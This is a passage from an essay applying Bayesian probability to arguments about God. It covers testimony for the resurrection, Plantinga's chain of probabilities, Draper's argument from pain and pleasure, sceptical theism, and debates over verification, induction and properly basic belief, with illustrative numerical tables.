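A billion would still be very strong evidence. Multiplied by the McGrews' other two figures, it would give 10¹⁴, enough to overcome a prior of 1 in a trillion but not 1 in 10⁴⁰. The McGrews answer that a shared hallucination as detailed as the appearances in the Gospels is almost impossible. But a less detailed experience might have been enough if the disciples, or the people who passed on their stories, added the details later.

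Stephen Smith (2026), in *Is Statistical Analysis an Appropriate Tool*, accuses the McGrews of inconsistency, because they value the witnesses' independence and then treat influence between witnesses as a further advantage. The charge is unfair as a point about probability, since dependence can strengthen evidence. His historical objection is better. Apart from visions such as Paul's, he finds only three people who are said to have seen Jesus individually: Peter, James and Mary Magdalene. The other appearances were to groups, whose members could shape each other's memories. Smith thinks the ancient sources are too poor for either side to apply Bayes' theorem to them, and would rather compare the Gospel accounts with modern reports of seeing Jesus.

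The sources may also share mistakes. Later Gospel writers knew earlier Gospels and drew on oral tradition. Paul wrote that more than 500 people saw Jesus at once, but his statement is only one report. Millican (2013) objects that Earman says too little about how anyone could know that witnesses were independent. For the resurrection, historians would have to establish independence using the same few books that contain the testimony.

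Swinburne uses a far smaller likelihood ratio. He suggests that evidence like ours about Jesus's life and resurrection would have a probability of 10% if God became human and 0.1% if he did not, a ratio of 100. Yet according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Resurrection of God Incarnate*, he puts the probability that Jesus was God incarnate and rose from the dead at about 97%. With a ratio of 100, this requires a prior of about 25%, so his conclusion depends mostly on his earlier arguments for God.

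### Do the probabilities dwindle?

Even if the testimony is strong, Christianity requires more than a resurrection. In 2000, the Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that a historical case for it must establish a chain of claims:

1. God exists.
2. God would want to reveal something to humanity.
3. Jesus's teachings can reasonably be read as containing the central claims of Christianity.
4. Jesus rose from the dead.
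5. By raising him, God endorsed his teachings.
6. Those central claims are true.

Plantinga estimated the probability of each claim assuming the earlier ones were true. He started with a generous 90% for God's existence, but after multiplying all six probabilities he could say only that the last claim was at least 21% probable. Six steps of 77% each would give about the same result. He concluded that history could not support serious Christian belief.

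Multiplying along the chain is correct if each probability already takes all the evidence into account. The McGrews object that Plantinga estimated the probability of God's existence before considering the evidence for the resurrection. Lydia McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, gives the analogy of getting an email from a man in Croatia, a country you have never heard of. Before reading it, you would have thought it improbable that any Croatians existed. The email is direct evidence that this man exists, so it also makes the existence of Croatians much more probable.

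The same can happen with God. Suppose that God's existence starts at 50%, and that there is a 1% chance that God, if he exists, would raise Jesus. Suppose also that the testimony is 1,000 times as probable if God raised Jesus as under either of the other possibilities:

| Hypothesis | Before the testimony | After the testimony |
|---|---|---|
| God exists and raised Jesus | 0.5% | 83% |
| God exists and did not raise Jesus | 49.5% | 8% |
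| There is no God | 50% | 8% |

The probability that God exists rises from 50% to about 92%. The resurrection is still less probable than God's existence, as it must be, but the original 50% did not limit either probability.

Thomas Crisp defended a version of Plantinga's objection in 2009, arguing that we have little idea how probable the testimony would be if all we knew was that some god existed, so we can't say that it raises the probability of theism much. McGrew replies that we can often tell that a likelihood ratio is large without knowing both of its parts. For example, we don't know how likely a Croatian is to write to us, but we know that an email from one would be much less likely if there were no Croatians.

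Still, the example depends on the 1% chance that God would raise Jesus. If that chance were 1 in a million, the same testimony would give the resurrection a probability of about 0.05% and leave theism at about 50%. McGrew's reply shows that evidence for a later claim can raise the probability of an earlier one, but how much it does so depends on what God would be likely to do, which is also one of the hardest questions in the fine-tuning argument.

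### What a court could do

In 1729, the English bishop Thomas Sherlock published *The Tryal of the Witnesses of the Resurrection of Jesus*, in which lawyers argue over whether the apostles gave false evidence and a jury acquits them. In a real trial, the lawyers could have cross-examined the apostles separately, asking each one where he was standing, how long the meeting lasted and whom he first told about it. They could also have asked Paul to name some of the 500 witnesses he mentioned and called them to testify. If investigators had acted quickly enough, they could have searched the tomb.

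Historians can compare the surviving texts with each other, with other ancient writings and with archaeological finds, but they can't question the witnesses. The McGrews cite the legal principle that small discrepancies between witnesses count against collusion, and the Gospels do disagree about details, such as which women went to the tomb. This is some evidence against a rehearsed story. But writers who each changed a common source would also produce discrepancies, and it is hard to tell which happened without questioning them. Nobody can ask the disciples how much they talked to each other before they described what they saw, as investigators could ask the FBI examiners in the Mayfield case how their colleagues had influenced them.

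## Pain and pleasure as evidence against God: Draper's argument

Swinburne accepts that suffering makes God's existence somewhat less probable. In 1989, Paul Draper argued that the whole pattern of pain and pleasure makes it much less probable. Most pain and pleasure helps animals survive and reproduce. A burn hurts enough to make an animal pull away from the fire, and food tastes best when the animal is hungry. Draper thinks we should expect this pattern if nobody looks after animals' welfare, and that it would be much more surprising if a perfectly good God did.

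### The hypothesis of indifference

Draper took his strategy from Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, as Howard-Snyder (1994) explains in *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role*. Philo, one of Hume's characters, considers whether the first causes of the universe are perfectly good, perfectly malicious, a mixture of the two, or neither. He rejects the first option because the world contains too much misery, and the second because it contains too much happiness. He also rejects a mixture because the world's laws are too steady to suggest a battle between good and evil powers. Philo concludes that the source of everything probably "has no more regard to good above ill than to heat above cold".

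Draper's hypothesis of indifference is that neither the nature nor the condition of sentient beings on Earth results from benevolent or malevolent actions by nonhuman persons. Sentient beings are those that can feel. He compares this hypothesis with theism:

likelihood ratio = probability of the facts about pain and pleasure if indifference is true ÷ probability of the same facts if theism is true

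This is different from arguing that evil disproves God. The simplest argument of that kind is that an all-powerful and perfectly good being would allow no evil. But a good God might permit an evil for a greater good, just as a parent permits a painful operation. William Rowe argued in 1979 that some evils serve no greater good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* gives his example of a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire.

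Draper doesn't have to show that any particular pain is pointless, because suffering can be compatible with God's existence and still be evidence against it. In the same way, a silent smoke alarm is evidence against a fire even though there could still be one. Draper also counts pleasure along with pain, so nobody can answer him just by pointing out that life contains many good things. Nor does his argument require indifference to be probable. Indifference and theism can't both be true, so if indifference is more probable than theism, the probability of theism must be below 50%.

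### Useful and useless pain

Draper divides the facts into three groups and asks how probable each group is, given the ones before it.

Draper begins with the biologically useful pain and pleasure of moral agents, such as adult humans. Hearts and lungs help people survive and reproduce, and if indifference is true, we have no reason to expect pain and pleasure to be different. But pain is bad in itself and pleasure is good in itself, so God would have moral reasons for deciding who felt them and when. He would have a reason to give people pleasure even when it was biologically useless, and he could have made bodies that avoided fire without pain. Draper argues that we therefore have less reason to expect pain and pleasure to follow biological needs if God exists.

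The next group is the useful pain and pleasure of creatures that are not moral agents, including most animals. The last group is pain and pleasure with no biological use. Most of it either comes from something going wrong in the body, as with terminal cancer, or is of a kind that is normally useful but occurs when it can't help, as when someone burns to death. Natural selection would produce side effects like these, since it would not remove an animal's pain just because the animal was certain to die.

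Draper thinks the first and last groups are much more probable if indifference is true than if theism is, and the middle group is also more probable, but by less. If the three likelihood ratios were 4, 1.5 and 4, for example, the combined ratio would be 24. If theism and indifference had started out equally probable, indifference would then be 24 times as probable as theism.

Howard-Snyder doubts that the first ratio is large. Indifference alone gives no reason to expect useful pain. The expectation comes from what we know about hearts and lungs, which theists also know about. Draper's case therefore depends on how much God's possible moral reasons should weaken theists' expectation, and Howard-Snyder thinks they should weaken it only slightly. He compares Draper's evidence to knowing that a student called Pat comes from a class of 51 women and 49 men, which makes it only slightly more probable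 that Pat is a woman than a man.

Draper later developed the argument with a story about two long-lived aliens who watch life evolve on Earth. Perrine and Wykstra describe the story in *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*. One alien, Natty, believes that minds depend on the physical world, and the other, Theo, believes in God. Both have seen that most seedlings die. When the first creatures that can feel appear, Natty confidently predicts that most of them will die young too. Theo is less sure, because a good God might take more care of a creature that can suffer. Natty turns out to be right, and the same thing happens each time a new kind of life appears.

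Perrine and Wykstra complain that Draper gives very little data, such as how many ants die young compared with fawns. Another weakness of the story as a test is that philosophers invented Theo's predictions after learning how evolution turned out, whereas the Philadelphia forecasters gave a probability of rain before they knew whether it would fall.

### What an added assumption costs

A theist can reply that God has a purpose that explains the pattern, but anyone whose hypothesis fits the evidence badly can make the same kind of reply. Perrine and Wykstra illustrate the problem with a student who sees Wykstra at Mass and concludes that he is a Roman Catholic. She then learns that he takes communion every Sunday at a Protestant church. She could suppose that the Vatican has sent him on a secret mission to divide the Protestants. This would fit everything she has seen, but it is unlikely because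 very few Catholics have secret missions.

The cost is easy to calculate. Suppose that theism and indifference both start at 50%. The facts about pain and pleasure have a probability of 50% if indifference is true and only 5% if God exists, unless God has a certain purpose that would also raise their probability to 50%. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that God, if he exists, has this purpose. Theism's 50% must then be divided between the version with the purpose and the version without it:

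| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Probability of the facts | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| God, with the purpose | 10% | 50% | 0.05 | 16% |
| God, without the purpose | 40% | 5% | 0.02 | 6% |
| Indifference | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 78% |

The possibility that God had the purpose raises theism's final probability from 9% to 22%. Someone who looked only at the first version of theism, which fits the evidence perfectly, and gave it all of theism's prior probability would wrongly leave theism at 50%. If there were a 90% chance that God had the purpose, theism would end at 48%.

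The table also helps to settle a dispute between Draper and the philosopher Richard Otte. Draper took Otte to be arguing that suffering is no problem for Christians, Jews or Muslims, because their religions already include it. In the table, the probability of the version of theism that leads us to expect the facts rises from 10% to 16%, but it can't be higher than the probability of theism as a whole, which has fallen to 22%. In *Divine Hiddenness and Other Evidence*, Anderson and Russell (2021) respond to a similar defence against different evidence, the fact that many people have no sense of God's presence.

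Supporters of indifference would also have to divide their prior if they added an assumption just to explain useful pain. Draper avoids this by treating the fact that bodies are organised for survival as something both sides already know.

Adding assumptions to a hypothesis can be reasonable when there is separate evidence for them. Perrine and Wykstra imagine two 19th-century physicists who disagree about whether matter is continuous or made of tiny grains. No grains appear however finely anyone slices it, which seems to favour the continuous view. But Lord Rayleigh calculated that a film of olive oil on a pond was only about a billionth of a metre thick, so any grains had to be far too small to see or slice. Nearly all of the grain hypothesis's probability was then in a version that gave no reason to expect slicing to reveal grains, so the failure to find them hardly counted against it.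 A theist similarly needs evidence that God has the purpose, separate from the suffering it is supposed to explain.

### Free will, character and regular laws

A theodicy is an explanation of why God permits evil. According to one popular theodicy, God wants people to choose freely between good and evil, so he has to let them harm each other. According to another, people can't develop courage or compassion in a world without danger or suffering.

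These purposes pass the first half of the test quite well, since a good God might well value freedom and character. It is less clear how much they would raise the probability of the facts. Human freedom doesn't explain cancer, and animals suffered for hundreds of millions of years before humans existed to learn from it. Rowe chose the fawn partly because neither theodicy seems to apply to it. Suppose it is 90% probable that God wants people to be free, but this desire would raise the probability of the facts only from 5% to 8%. The probability of theism is then 13%, compared with 9% without the theodicy.

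Draper uses life after death as an example of an assumption that might help theism. It would have to be very probable if God exists and make the facts about pain and pleasure much more probable than they are under indifference. Perrine and Wykstra point out that the second requirement is too strict, because making the facts about equally probable would be enough to remove Draper's evidence. But an afterlife doesn't seem to do even that. It might compensate animals for their pain, but it gives us no reason to expect the pain to help them survive.

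A more promising theodicy is that God wants the world to run on regular laws. Creatures that evolved under such laws would probably feel pain when something threatened their survival, and sometimes when the pain was useless. This theodicy fits the facts much better than the free will theodicy does. But it must also be likely if God exists, which is harder to show, because God might value regular laws and still prefer to make occasional exceptions, such as sparing a fawn from burning.

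### Other evidence for God

Someone could accept all of this and still think that God probably exists. In the 1997 version of the argument, quoted in The Secular Frontier's *William Lane Craig on the Evidential Argument from Evolution* (2019), Draper concludes that theism is very probably false "other evidence held equal". If pain and pleasure favour indifference by 10 to 1, but Swinburne's other evidence favours theism by 50 to 1, the probability of theism rises from 50% to 83%.

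Draper doesn't think theism has advantages large enough to do this, and he considers naturalism, the view that minds depend on the physical world, much simpler. He accepts that theists can count the existence of conscious life in their favour. But he takes conscious life for granted in his argument and uses only the distribution of its pain and pleasure as evidence, so the two pieces of evidence can be combined without counting anything twice.

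Alvin Plantinga replied that a theist could accept Draper's comparison and still believe in God rationally on the basis of religious experience. Silver (2002) argues that this defence fails. According to The Secular Web, Draper also answered that his conclusion could matter even if it didn't make most religious belief irrational. That seems right, since evidence can be worth knowing even when other evidence outweighs it.

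### Sceptical theism

Sceptical theists argue that if God existed, we should not expect to know his reasons for permitting suffering, and they do not propose any. If a beginner at chess sees no point in a grandmaster's move, that is hardly evidence that it has none. Similarly, a doctor can't conclude that a dropped needle is free of bacteria just because it looks clean, since it would look the same with bacteria on it.

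This is a strong reply to Rowe, who concluded that there is probably no reason for the fawn's suffering because we can't see one. Draper doesn't draw that inference. Peter van Inwagen and Michael Bergmann answer him by claiming that we can't tell how probable the facts about pain and pleasure would be if God existed. Van Inwagen suggests that, for all we know, God could have made higher creatures only in a world that either has a pattern of suffering like ours or is massively irregular.

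Draper answers that God is just as likely to have unknown reasons to *prevent* this pattern as to permit it. If so, the unknown reasons cancel out, and we have to rely on the ones we know. Some philosophers also test the sceptical reply by applying it to Philo's second hypothesis. *Skeptical Demonism* considers a perfectly malicious creator alongside a perfectly good one. Believers in the malicious creator could say that friendship and music serve terrible purposes beyond human understanding. If the reply protects both hypotheses equally well, it gives no reason to prefer the good creator.

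Perrine and Wykstra defend the more moderate view that Theo should learn from her first wrong prediction. She first assumed that she could easily see what God would want. After the first sentient creatures fare as badly as the seedlings, she should give more probability to a version of theism on which God values regular laws and has some reasons she can't see. Her later predictions will then be about as good as Natty's.

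Theo improves, but she can't recover what she lost in the first round. In the table above, the version of theism with the purpose rises from a fifth of theism's probability to about 70%, while theism as a whole falls from 50% to 22%. To avoid that loss, Theo would have needed good reasons to favour the better version from the start. Perrine and Wykstra think other evidence might provide those reasons, and that Draper has to show that it doesn't.

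### Can we know what God would create?

Sceptical theism may cause as much trouble for believers as for Draper. In *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts*, Climenhaga gives an example in which theism starts with a probability of 90%. The evils we observe have a probability of 1 in 10 if there is no God and 1 in 1,000 if there is one, so the probability of theism falls to about 8%. A sceptical theist might reply that the probability of these evils if God exists is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1. But then the final probability of theism could be anything from 0 to about 99%.

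More evidence can't raise the bottom of that range, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Even if the stars moved to spell the Nicene Creed, a sceptical theist of this kind could not say that God probably existed. Climenhaga concludes that anyone this ignorant of God's reasons should be agnostic, but that the stars example is a good reason to think we aren't this ignorant.

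Some sceptical theists might claim ignorance only about individual evils, such as the fawn's death. Simek (2025) argues in *The Limits of Skeptical Theism* that ignorance can't be limited in this way, because the probability of all the evils together depends on the probability of each one given the others. Ignorance about each of these probabilities therefore leads to ignorance about the combined probability.

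If we didn't know God's reasons, it would also be hard to say that he would probably create life, as the fine-tuning argument requires, or raise Jesus from the dead. God might even have reasons to deceive people about an afterlife. In *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, Wielenberg agrees that there are grounds for distrusting divine testimony, but he argues that they come from the amount of unexplained evil and what he considers God's record of deception, not from sceptical theism itself.

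Some sceptical theists respond by giving up arguments like Swinburne's and hold, following Plantinga, that belief in God can be reasonable without them. Others claim to know some of what God wants. Perrine and Wykstra are confident that he values people doing right and respecting one another, but unsure how these goods relate to particular cases of suffering. They compare us to a young child who knows that her parents love her but doesn't understand why they let a doctor pump her stomach.

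On this moderate view, a theist could expect God to create people without being able to predict how much they would suffer. But critics can use the same knowledge of God's values. If he probably wants people to exist because he cares about them, he probably also has some reason to spare them pain. Draper only needs to know that our world's pain would be less probable if God existed than under indifference. That doesn't require exact probabilities, just as seeing that one tree is taller than another doesn't require knowing the height of either.

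Climenhaga suggests that sceptical theists should claim only that our ignorance makes suffering less improbable under theism than it first seems. In the earlier example, raising the probability of the facts under theism from 5% to 25% would cut the ratio against theism from 10 to 2. Suffering would still be evidence against God, but much weaker.

### Using all the evidence

The requirement of total evidence is the rule that we should take account of all the relevant evidence we have. Draper (2020) defends it in *In Defense of the Requirement of Total Evidence*. Sikorski quotes an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in which a judge makes an obvious mistake by ignoring some of the relevant facts when deciding how probable it is that a defendant is guilty. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, connects the requirement with choosing the narrowest relevant reference class,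 such as older Americans instead of all Americans.

Draper accuses many defenders of theism of breaking this rule by "understating" their evidence. They mention a general fact that supports theism and leave out details that count against it. The Secular Frontier's *Paul Draper, the Fallacy of Understated Evidence, Theism, and Naturalism* lists several examples. The universe may be surprisingly intelligible, but people have understood much of it without mentioning God. It may have had a beginning, but humans occupy no special place or time in it.

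Draper makes the same complaint about fine-tuning. The Secular Frontier's *Hostility of the Universe to Life* (2013) discusses how a universe with the right constants for life can still be hostile to it. The philosopher Robin Collins, in *Design Defended*, quotes Draper's objection that the only intelligent life we know of is human, although God could have made other kinds. Suppose a life-permitting universe is 100 times as probable if God exists but, given such a universe, its hostility to life is 20 times as probable if God doesn't. Together, the two facts favour theism by only 5 to 1.

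Sikorski considers the criminalist's paradox in forensic science a promising counterexample to the requirement. A fingerprint examiner who knows that the suspect has confessed might be right more often if she took the confession into account, but the jury would then count the confession twice. The paradox depends on dividing the work between two people, however. The jury should still use all the evidence, and someone deciding whether God exists has to do both jobs.

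Draper's own argument has to meet the same standard. People enjoy music and sunsets, and these pleasures have no obvious survival value. Draper allows that the enjoyment of beauty may fit theism better, but he treats it as separate from the facts about good and evil that his argument explains. Perrine and Wykstra object that this comes close to saying that the hypothesis of indifference best fits whatever facts don't fit theism better. Draper could answer by listing the facts about pain and pleasure before asking which hypothesis each one favours, as doctors can list a ward's unexplained deaths before anyone looks at the duty roster.

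## Can the standards be applied to God? The main answers

Swinburne and Draper disagree about whether God probably exists, but both think that evidence can make his existence more or less probable. Other philosophers reject this starting point. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer thought that "God exists" is meaningless, so evidence can't support it. According to John Norton's theory of induction, there are no general rules that could be carried over from forecasting storms to arguments about God. Alvin Plantinga holds that belief in God can be reasonable without being inferred from evidence.

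### One set of criteria for every subject

In an extract from *Was Jesus God?*, introduced by McHugh for Oxford University Press, Swinburne claims that the criteria for judging a detective's hypothesis "apply generally" in science and history. A hypothesis should be simple, lead us to expect the evidence, and fit what we already know. A theory about one planet, for example, has to fit how the other planets behave.

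Swinburne's best argument is that narrower rules exclude too much. Hume thought people could learn that one thing causes another only by repeatedly seeing the first followed by the second, and nobody has repeatedly seen a god make a universe. In *Why Hume and Kant were mistaken in rejecting natural theology*, Swinburne replies that evidence can support hypotheses about things that are unobservable or the only ones of their kind. He also denies that we learn what a cause is only by watching regular sequences, because we are aware of causing something when we move our own hands. In his view, we can therefore understand a single act of creation without having seen others like it. Anyone who wants to put God beyond the reach of evidence needs a rule that still allows scientists to reason about atoms and the Big Bang.

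But the same criteria can carry very different weight in different cases. Theism is so broad that there is no background knowledge left for it to fit, and Swinburne accepts that if two hypotheses that broad fit the evidence equally well, we must choose between them by simplicity alone. A detective who could choose between two suspects only by which story was simpler would have a weak case.

Mealand (1984), in *Philosophy of Rational Belief*, compares belief in God with beliefs about the historical past, which nobody can observe directly either. He thinks common criteria apply to both, including successful prediction, but he ranks accuracy above simplicity. On that ranking, a complicated hypothesis that got the amount of suffering right could be better than a simple one that led us to expect much less. Mealand also expects the criteria to conflict, so people who accept all of them may still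 disagree. For example, *The Failure of Supernatural Hypotheses* (2000) accepts Swinburne's appeal to common criteria but argues that they favour naturalism.

### Could anything count against God?

Ayer was a logical positivist. Logical positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or if experience could count for or against it. In *God talk is nonsense*, he argues that if "God exists" means only that nature is regular, no religious person will accept it as a statement of their faith. If it refers to a being beyond nature, he says, it is neither true nor false, and "it cannot be even probable that a god exists". On this view Draper's argument fails along with Swinburne's, because "God exists" is not a hypothesis that suffering could count against.

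Ayer's choice leaves out believers who may think that God is known through the regularity of nature but is distinct from it, as a burglar is known through his fingerprints. *Ayer on religious language* points out that, under Ayer's principle, having some grounds for thinking a statement true is enough to verify it, even if those grounds fall far short of proof. So if an orderly universe is more probable with a God than without one, "God exists" passes the test. Ayer could deny that it is more probable, but he would then be disputing a likelihood ratio rather than the meaning of a word. His principle may also fail its own test, since it doesn't seem to be true by definition and it is hard to say what experience would count against it.

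In 1950 Antony Flew tried a different approach because he thought the arguments between positivists and their opponents had become sterile. *Theology & Falsification* tells a story about two explorers who find a clearing full of flowers and weeds. One says a gardener tends it. They keep watch, put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nobody comes. The believer concludes the gardener is invisible, intangible, silent and without scent. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

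Flew argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so a person who can't say what would count against a claim hasn't claimed anything. He thought believers often reach this point by qualifying their claims. They say that God loves us as a father loves his children, and when a child dies of cancer they add that his love is "inscrutable". The sceptical theists who answered Draper also face the question of what would count against their claim.

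The replies appeared with Flew's essay in a symposium. R. M. Hare conceded Flew's point and suggested that religion consists of something other than assertions. He compared it to a driver's basic trust that steel will hold, which no number of safe journeys could prove. Basil Mitchell did not concede the point. He thought pain obviously counts against God's love, but not decisively. That it counts at all is why theologians find it such a problem (Flew, Hare and Mitchell, 1971, *Theology & Falsification*).

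Forecasters make claims of this kind every day. A 70% chance of rain is a meaningful forecast even though no single dry day could refute it, because each dry day counts against it. A dry day has a probability of 30% under this forecast and 50% under a rival forecast of a 50% chance of rain, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.6. Ten dry days in a row, if independent, give a ratio of about 0.006.

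In Mitchell's own example, a partisan in a wartime resistance spends a night talking to a stranger, who says he secretly commands the resistance. The partisan is completely convinced. Afterwards the stranger sometimes helps the partisan's friends and sometimes, in police uniform, hands them over to the enemy. The partisan goes on trusting him. Mitchell asks how long he can do so before his trust becomes silly, and answers that nobody can say in advance, because that depends partly on how strong the first impression was.

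With some numbers, the partisan could work out in advance how sure he should be after any record of help and refusals. Suppose that after the first night he is 95% sure the stranger is an ally, and thinks an ally would grant 60% of requests for help and a traitor only 30%. The likelihood ratio of ally to traitor is then 2 for each request granted and 4/7 for each refusal. If the stranger grants 3 of the first 10 requests, the partisan should be about 75% sure he is an ally. If he grants 6 of the first 20, the partisan should be about 32% sure.

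The calculation also raises a problem for Mitchell's answer. If the stranger's help raises the probability that he is an ally, his refusal to help must lower it. Likewise, someone who counts answered prayers as evidence for God must count unanswered ones as evidence against him, though perhaps much weaker evidence. Mitchell accepts that things can count against belief, but he also says that a Christian's faith rules out treating that belief as a provisional hypothesis to discard if experience tells against it. A person can keep a promise to trust somebody who now seems unlikely to be an ally, but it is harder to see how the promise could stop the evidence from lowering that probability.

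Flew asked what future event would disprove God's existence, but a hypothesis can also gain support from facts that everyone already knows. *Science, Confirmation, and the Theistic Hypothesis* explains the philosopher George Schlesinger's argument that theism does. If an all-powerful being wants creatures who can respond to him, such creatures are certain to exist. Otherwise their existence is not certain, so the fact that they exist supports theism. Swinburne agrees that it doesn't matter whether the evidence came before or after the hypothesis, and the order makes no difference in Bayes' theorem. But Schlesinger's hypothesis includes the creator's wish for such creatures, which lowers its prior probability, just as defining the designer as wanting life lowered the prior of the design hypothesis.

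### Verification after death

John Hick, another British philosopher, thought believers could meet the positivists' demand directly. In *Theology and Verification*, Hick (1960) imagines two men travelling the only road there is. One believes it leads to a Celestial City, and the other believes it leads nowhere. They expect the same things along the way and disagree only about the end, but when they turn the last corner, they will find out which of them was right. Their disagreement is therefore about facts, even though nothing on the journey before then can settle it.

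If there is life after death, people will find out that there is, but if there isn't, nobody will ever discover that. Hick therefore thought the Christian claim could be verified but not falsified. He compared it to the claim that the decimals of pi contain three sevens in a row, which a mathematician could confirm by finding them but could never refute by failing to. (Three sevens do in fact occur, but a much longer run would make the same point.)

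Hick required an experience of both the fulfilment of God's purpose for human beings, as the New Testament describes it, and communion with God as revealed in Christ. Surviving death would not be enough, since that might be a surprising natural fact. Nielsen, in *Eschatological Verification*, objects that this is circular. Someone who doesn't understand what "God" means won't understand "God's purpose" or "Christ" either, so describing the experiences in those words can't give the word "God" a factual meaning. Hick had compared believers to children, who have some idea of what being an adult is like before they grow up, but Nielsen answers that children see adults every day.

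*Eschatological Falsification* (1976) argues that on Hick's own assumptions God's existence could also be falsified after death. In the first edition of an earlier book, Hick had described meeting an all-powerful and wholly evil being as an experience that would falsify it. The criticism does little to weaken Hick's position, because if experiences after death could count either for or against God's existence, there is more reason to think the claim that God exists has content.

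Hick's proposal concerns meaning, and he said plainly that the future experience is not evidence for theism now. He also held that theists and atheists need not expect different events during history. If that is right, everything that happens in this life has a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither Swinburne nor Draper can use it as evidence for or against theism. Similarly, a forecaster whose only forecast was for a date after everyone had died would be making a genuine claim, but nobody could use the result to decide whether to trust her.

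### What facts could support an inference about the origin of the universe?

Norton argues that good inductions don't share a form, and that facts about the subject, or its "matter", make an inference good. He calls this the material theory of induction. A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C can conclude that all bismuth does, but it would be foolish to conclude that all wax melts at 91 °C because a few samples do. The two arguments have the same form. They differ in strength because samples of an element, such as bismuth, generally share a melting point, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures.

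In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton also applies this to probability, rejecting the view that its rules govern every relation between evidence and conclusion. Forecasters can use past errors to correct a 70% figure because the same model's errors tend to recur. DNA experts can multiply frequencies because of how people inherit their genes. On Norton's theory, neither fact justifies calculating a probability for the origin of the universe, and anyone who wants to do so has to supply other facts.

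Physicists infer that the universe was once hot and dense from its expansion and the faint radiation that fills space, using laws they can test today. But these inferences go back only as far as the laws apply, and they can't explain why there are laws. If physicists discovered a process that produces universes, and how often it produces each kind, they would have a proper base rate. Theists might instead rely on facts about minds, which often create order on purpose, though every mind anyone has studied belongs to a creature with a brain.

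Norton thinks the principle that everything has a cause is empty and so cannot supply the missing fact. In his view, "cause" and "effect" are so poorly defined that people can make the principle fit any events by choosing what to call causes and effects. He is equally doubtful about principles that philosophers claim to know without evidence. He thinks the definite ones turn out to be false, as Kant's belief that space must obey Euclid's geometry did.

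Norton allows scientists to begin with hypotheses that they can't yet support. In 1917, for example, Einstein assumed that the universe was static, and Hubble's discovery that galaxies are moving apart later contradicted that assumption. A theist could likewise begin by assuming that an unlimited mind would want an orderly world. But this assumption would eventually need support, and it isn't clear what discovery could provide it.

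Critics of the material theory ask where the licensing facts come from. Chemists know only by induction that elements have uniform melting points, and that induction needs further facts to license it, and so on. Norton compares a mature science to a sculpture of six rods held up by taut cords, with no rod touching another. The rods all support one another, though each seems to hang from a higher one. He accepts that such support is circular but argues that the circularity is harmless. However, a well-developed theology might also consist of beliefs that support each other, so mutual support can't be enough to justify a set of beliefs. Norton answers that evidence eventually leaves only one such structure in each subject, which has happened in chemistry but not among the world's religions.

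Swinburne's argument that nobody can make predictions without preferring simple theories also challenges Norton. If somebody claims that gravity will obey different equations from tomorrow, a physicist could object that this conflicts with the rest of physics, but the claimant could adjust the rest of physics in the same way. Defenders of the material theory can reply that "simplicity" is usually shorthand for something more particular. For instance, people predict tides from a few regular cycles because they know that the Moon and Sun drive the tides. But this reply seems weakest against a rival theory that changes all the particular facts at once.

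In *The Justification(s) of Induction(s)*, Catton agrees with Norton that induction has no general form. He thinks a good induction rests on many unspoken deductive arguments, each using things people already believe about the subject. On both views, the question "Is induction reliable about God?" is too general to answer. One would have to ask about a particular inference and list its assumptions.

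### Belief without inference

Plantinga starts from ordinary beliefs that are reasonable even though nobody infers them from evidence. A woman who remembers having breakfast, for example, believes she had it without reasoning from her memory to that conclusion. He calls such beliefs "properly basic" and argues that belief in God can be one of them. It may arise when a person looks at the night sky or feels guilty, and it needs no argument from either.

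Many earlier philosophers counted as basic only self-evident truths, reports of one's own experience and perhaps the plain evidence of the senses. Plantinga pointed out that this rule excludes itself, because it isn't self-evident and nobody can see or feel that it is true.

The obvious worry is that any belief could then be basic. In the *Peanuts* comic strip, Linus believes that the Great Pumpkin rises from the pumpkin patch every Halloween. If Christians can believe in God without evidence, it seems Linus can believe in the Great Pumpkin too. Plantinga replied that people can reject one rule for what is basic and still accept another. Those who reject Ayer's test of meaning, for example, don't have to accept that every string of nonsense words means something. Plantinga thinks we should work out the right rule from clear examples of beliefs that are and aren't properly basic, and that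 Christians may include belief in God among their examples.

But believers in other religions, or in voodoo, can choose their own examples, and each community will end up with a rule that its own beliefs satisfy. Plantinga partly answers this in later work, where he argues that a belief amounts to knowledge only if it is true and comes from mental faculties that are working properly and aimed at truth. If God exists, he has probably given people a faculty for being aware of him, and if there is no Great Pumpkin, nobody has a faculty for detecting it. So whether belief in God is well founded depends on whether God exists, and Plantinga does not claim that philosophy can show that God exists.

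This is a good answer to a critic who says that belief in God is unreasonable even if it is true. It doesn't help someone undecided, because she would have to know whether God exists before she could tell whether the faculty was working. Researchers can test fingerprint examiners on prints from known sources, but nobody can test a sense of God this way. According to *Faith, Scepticism and Personal Identity*, the philosopher Terence Penelhum argues that believers do need arguments that don't assume what they set out to prove, although he is not hopeful about the traditional proofs.

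Plantinga agrees that argument can still undermine a basic belief. The woman should stop trusting her memory of breakfast if her family can show that she slept until noon. Draper's evidence could therefore matter even to someone who never relied on Swinburne's.

### When people with different priors converge

People who start far apart can end up agreeing if they share enough evidence. Suppose two people disagree about a new forecasting model that gives a 70% chance of rain on certain days, while the old model gives 50%. One thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the new model is right, the other thinks there is a 90% chance, and both are sure that one of the two models is. The days are independent, and it rains on exactly 70% of them:

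| Days observed | Likelihood ratio for the new model | Started at 0.1% | Started at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 50 | 61 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 3,700 | 79% | Over 99.99% |
| 200 | 14 million | 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

They still disagree widely after 50 days, but by day 200 they practically agree. They converge because neither started at exactly 0% or 100%, because they kept getting new data each day, and most importantly because they agreed on how probable rain was under each model.

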